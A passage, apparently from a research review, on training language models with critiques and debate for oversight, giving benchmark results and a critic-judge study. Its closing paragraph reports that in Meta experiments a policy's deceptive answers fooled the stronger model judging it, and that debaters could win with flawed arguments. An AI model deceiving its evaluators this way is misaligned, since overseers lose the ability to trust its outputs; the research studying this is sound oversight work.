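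$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\Big\|\,\pi_{\text{frozen}}(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\Big)$$

For each token, the loss measures the gap between the model's predictions without the comment and a frozen copy's predictions with it. Average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and from 38.2% to 42.7% on 121 graduate-level science questions. The higher scores are the best from many checkpoints, and the science score had fallen to 39.3% by the end of training.

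Bad comments can slightly lower accuracy. Given 16 attempts per science question, a different strong model solved 83.8% of the questions without comments, 92.4% with comments that had helped before, and 83.3% with comments that had hurt before. The method therefore trains only on comments that lead to a correct revision. This requires checking whether the revision is correct, so the method doesn't yet work for answers that nobody can check.

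### Long answers without an answer key

The closest test on long answers also used a cooperative critic. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter critic for creative writing and research reports. A judge, gpt-oss-120b, reads the original answer, the critique and the policy's revision. It rewards the critic if the critique identifies a real weakness, the policy follows the critique and the revision reduces that weakness. DPO then trains the policy to prefer its better revisions to its first drafts.

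On WritingBench, the policy's score rose from 72.3 to 76.0, and to 76.7 when the critic and policy took turns learning over three rounds. With gpt-oss-120b as an untrained critic, it reached 75.4. The content of the critiques mattered. Before any training of the policy, revising with the trained critic's comments raised the score by 2.8 points, compared with 1.0 for revising without comments and 0.6 for revising with comments written about a different answer.

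Three university students also compared answers from the original policy and the policy trained with the critic on 50 writing prompts. Most of them preferred the policy trained with the critic on 42 prompts and the original on 3, with 5 ties. This is direct evidence of better writing, but the study did not measure whether the judge's score and human preferences diverged over longer training.

The debate studies by Kenton, Wells, Elasky, Arcadia and their colleagues all used tasks whose results a program could check. Kenton's judge also ruled only on the final answer, so an author could win with a flawed argument that reached the right number. Kenton and colleagues think the most important question is whether debate helps with open-ended tasks. They warn that persuasive nonsense may be harder for a judge to recognize in those tasks than in mathematics, and suggest replacing the answer key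 with a stronger model. The Meta experiments showed a risk in this, because a policy's deceptive answers also fooled the stronger model used to measure the policy's quality.
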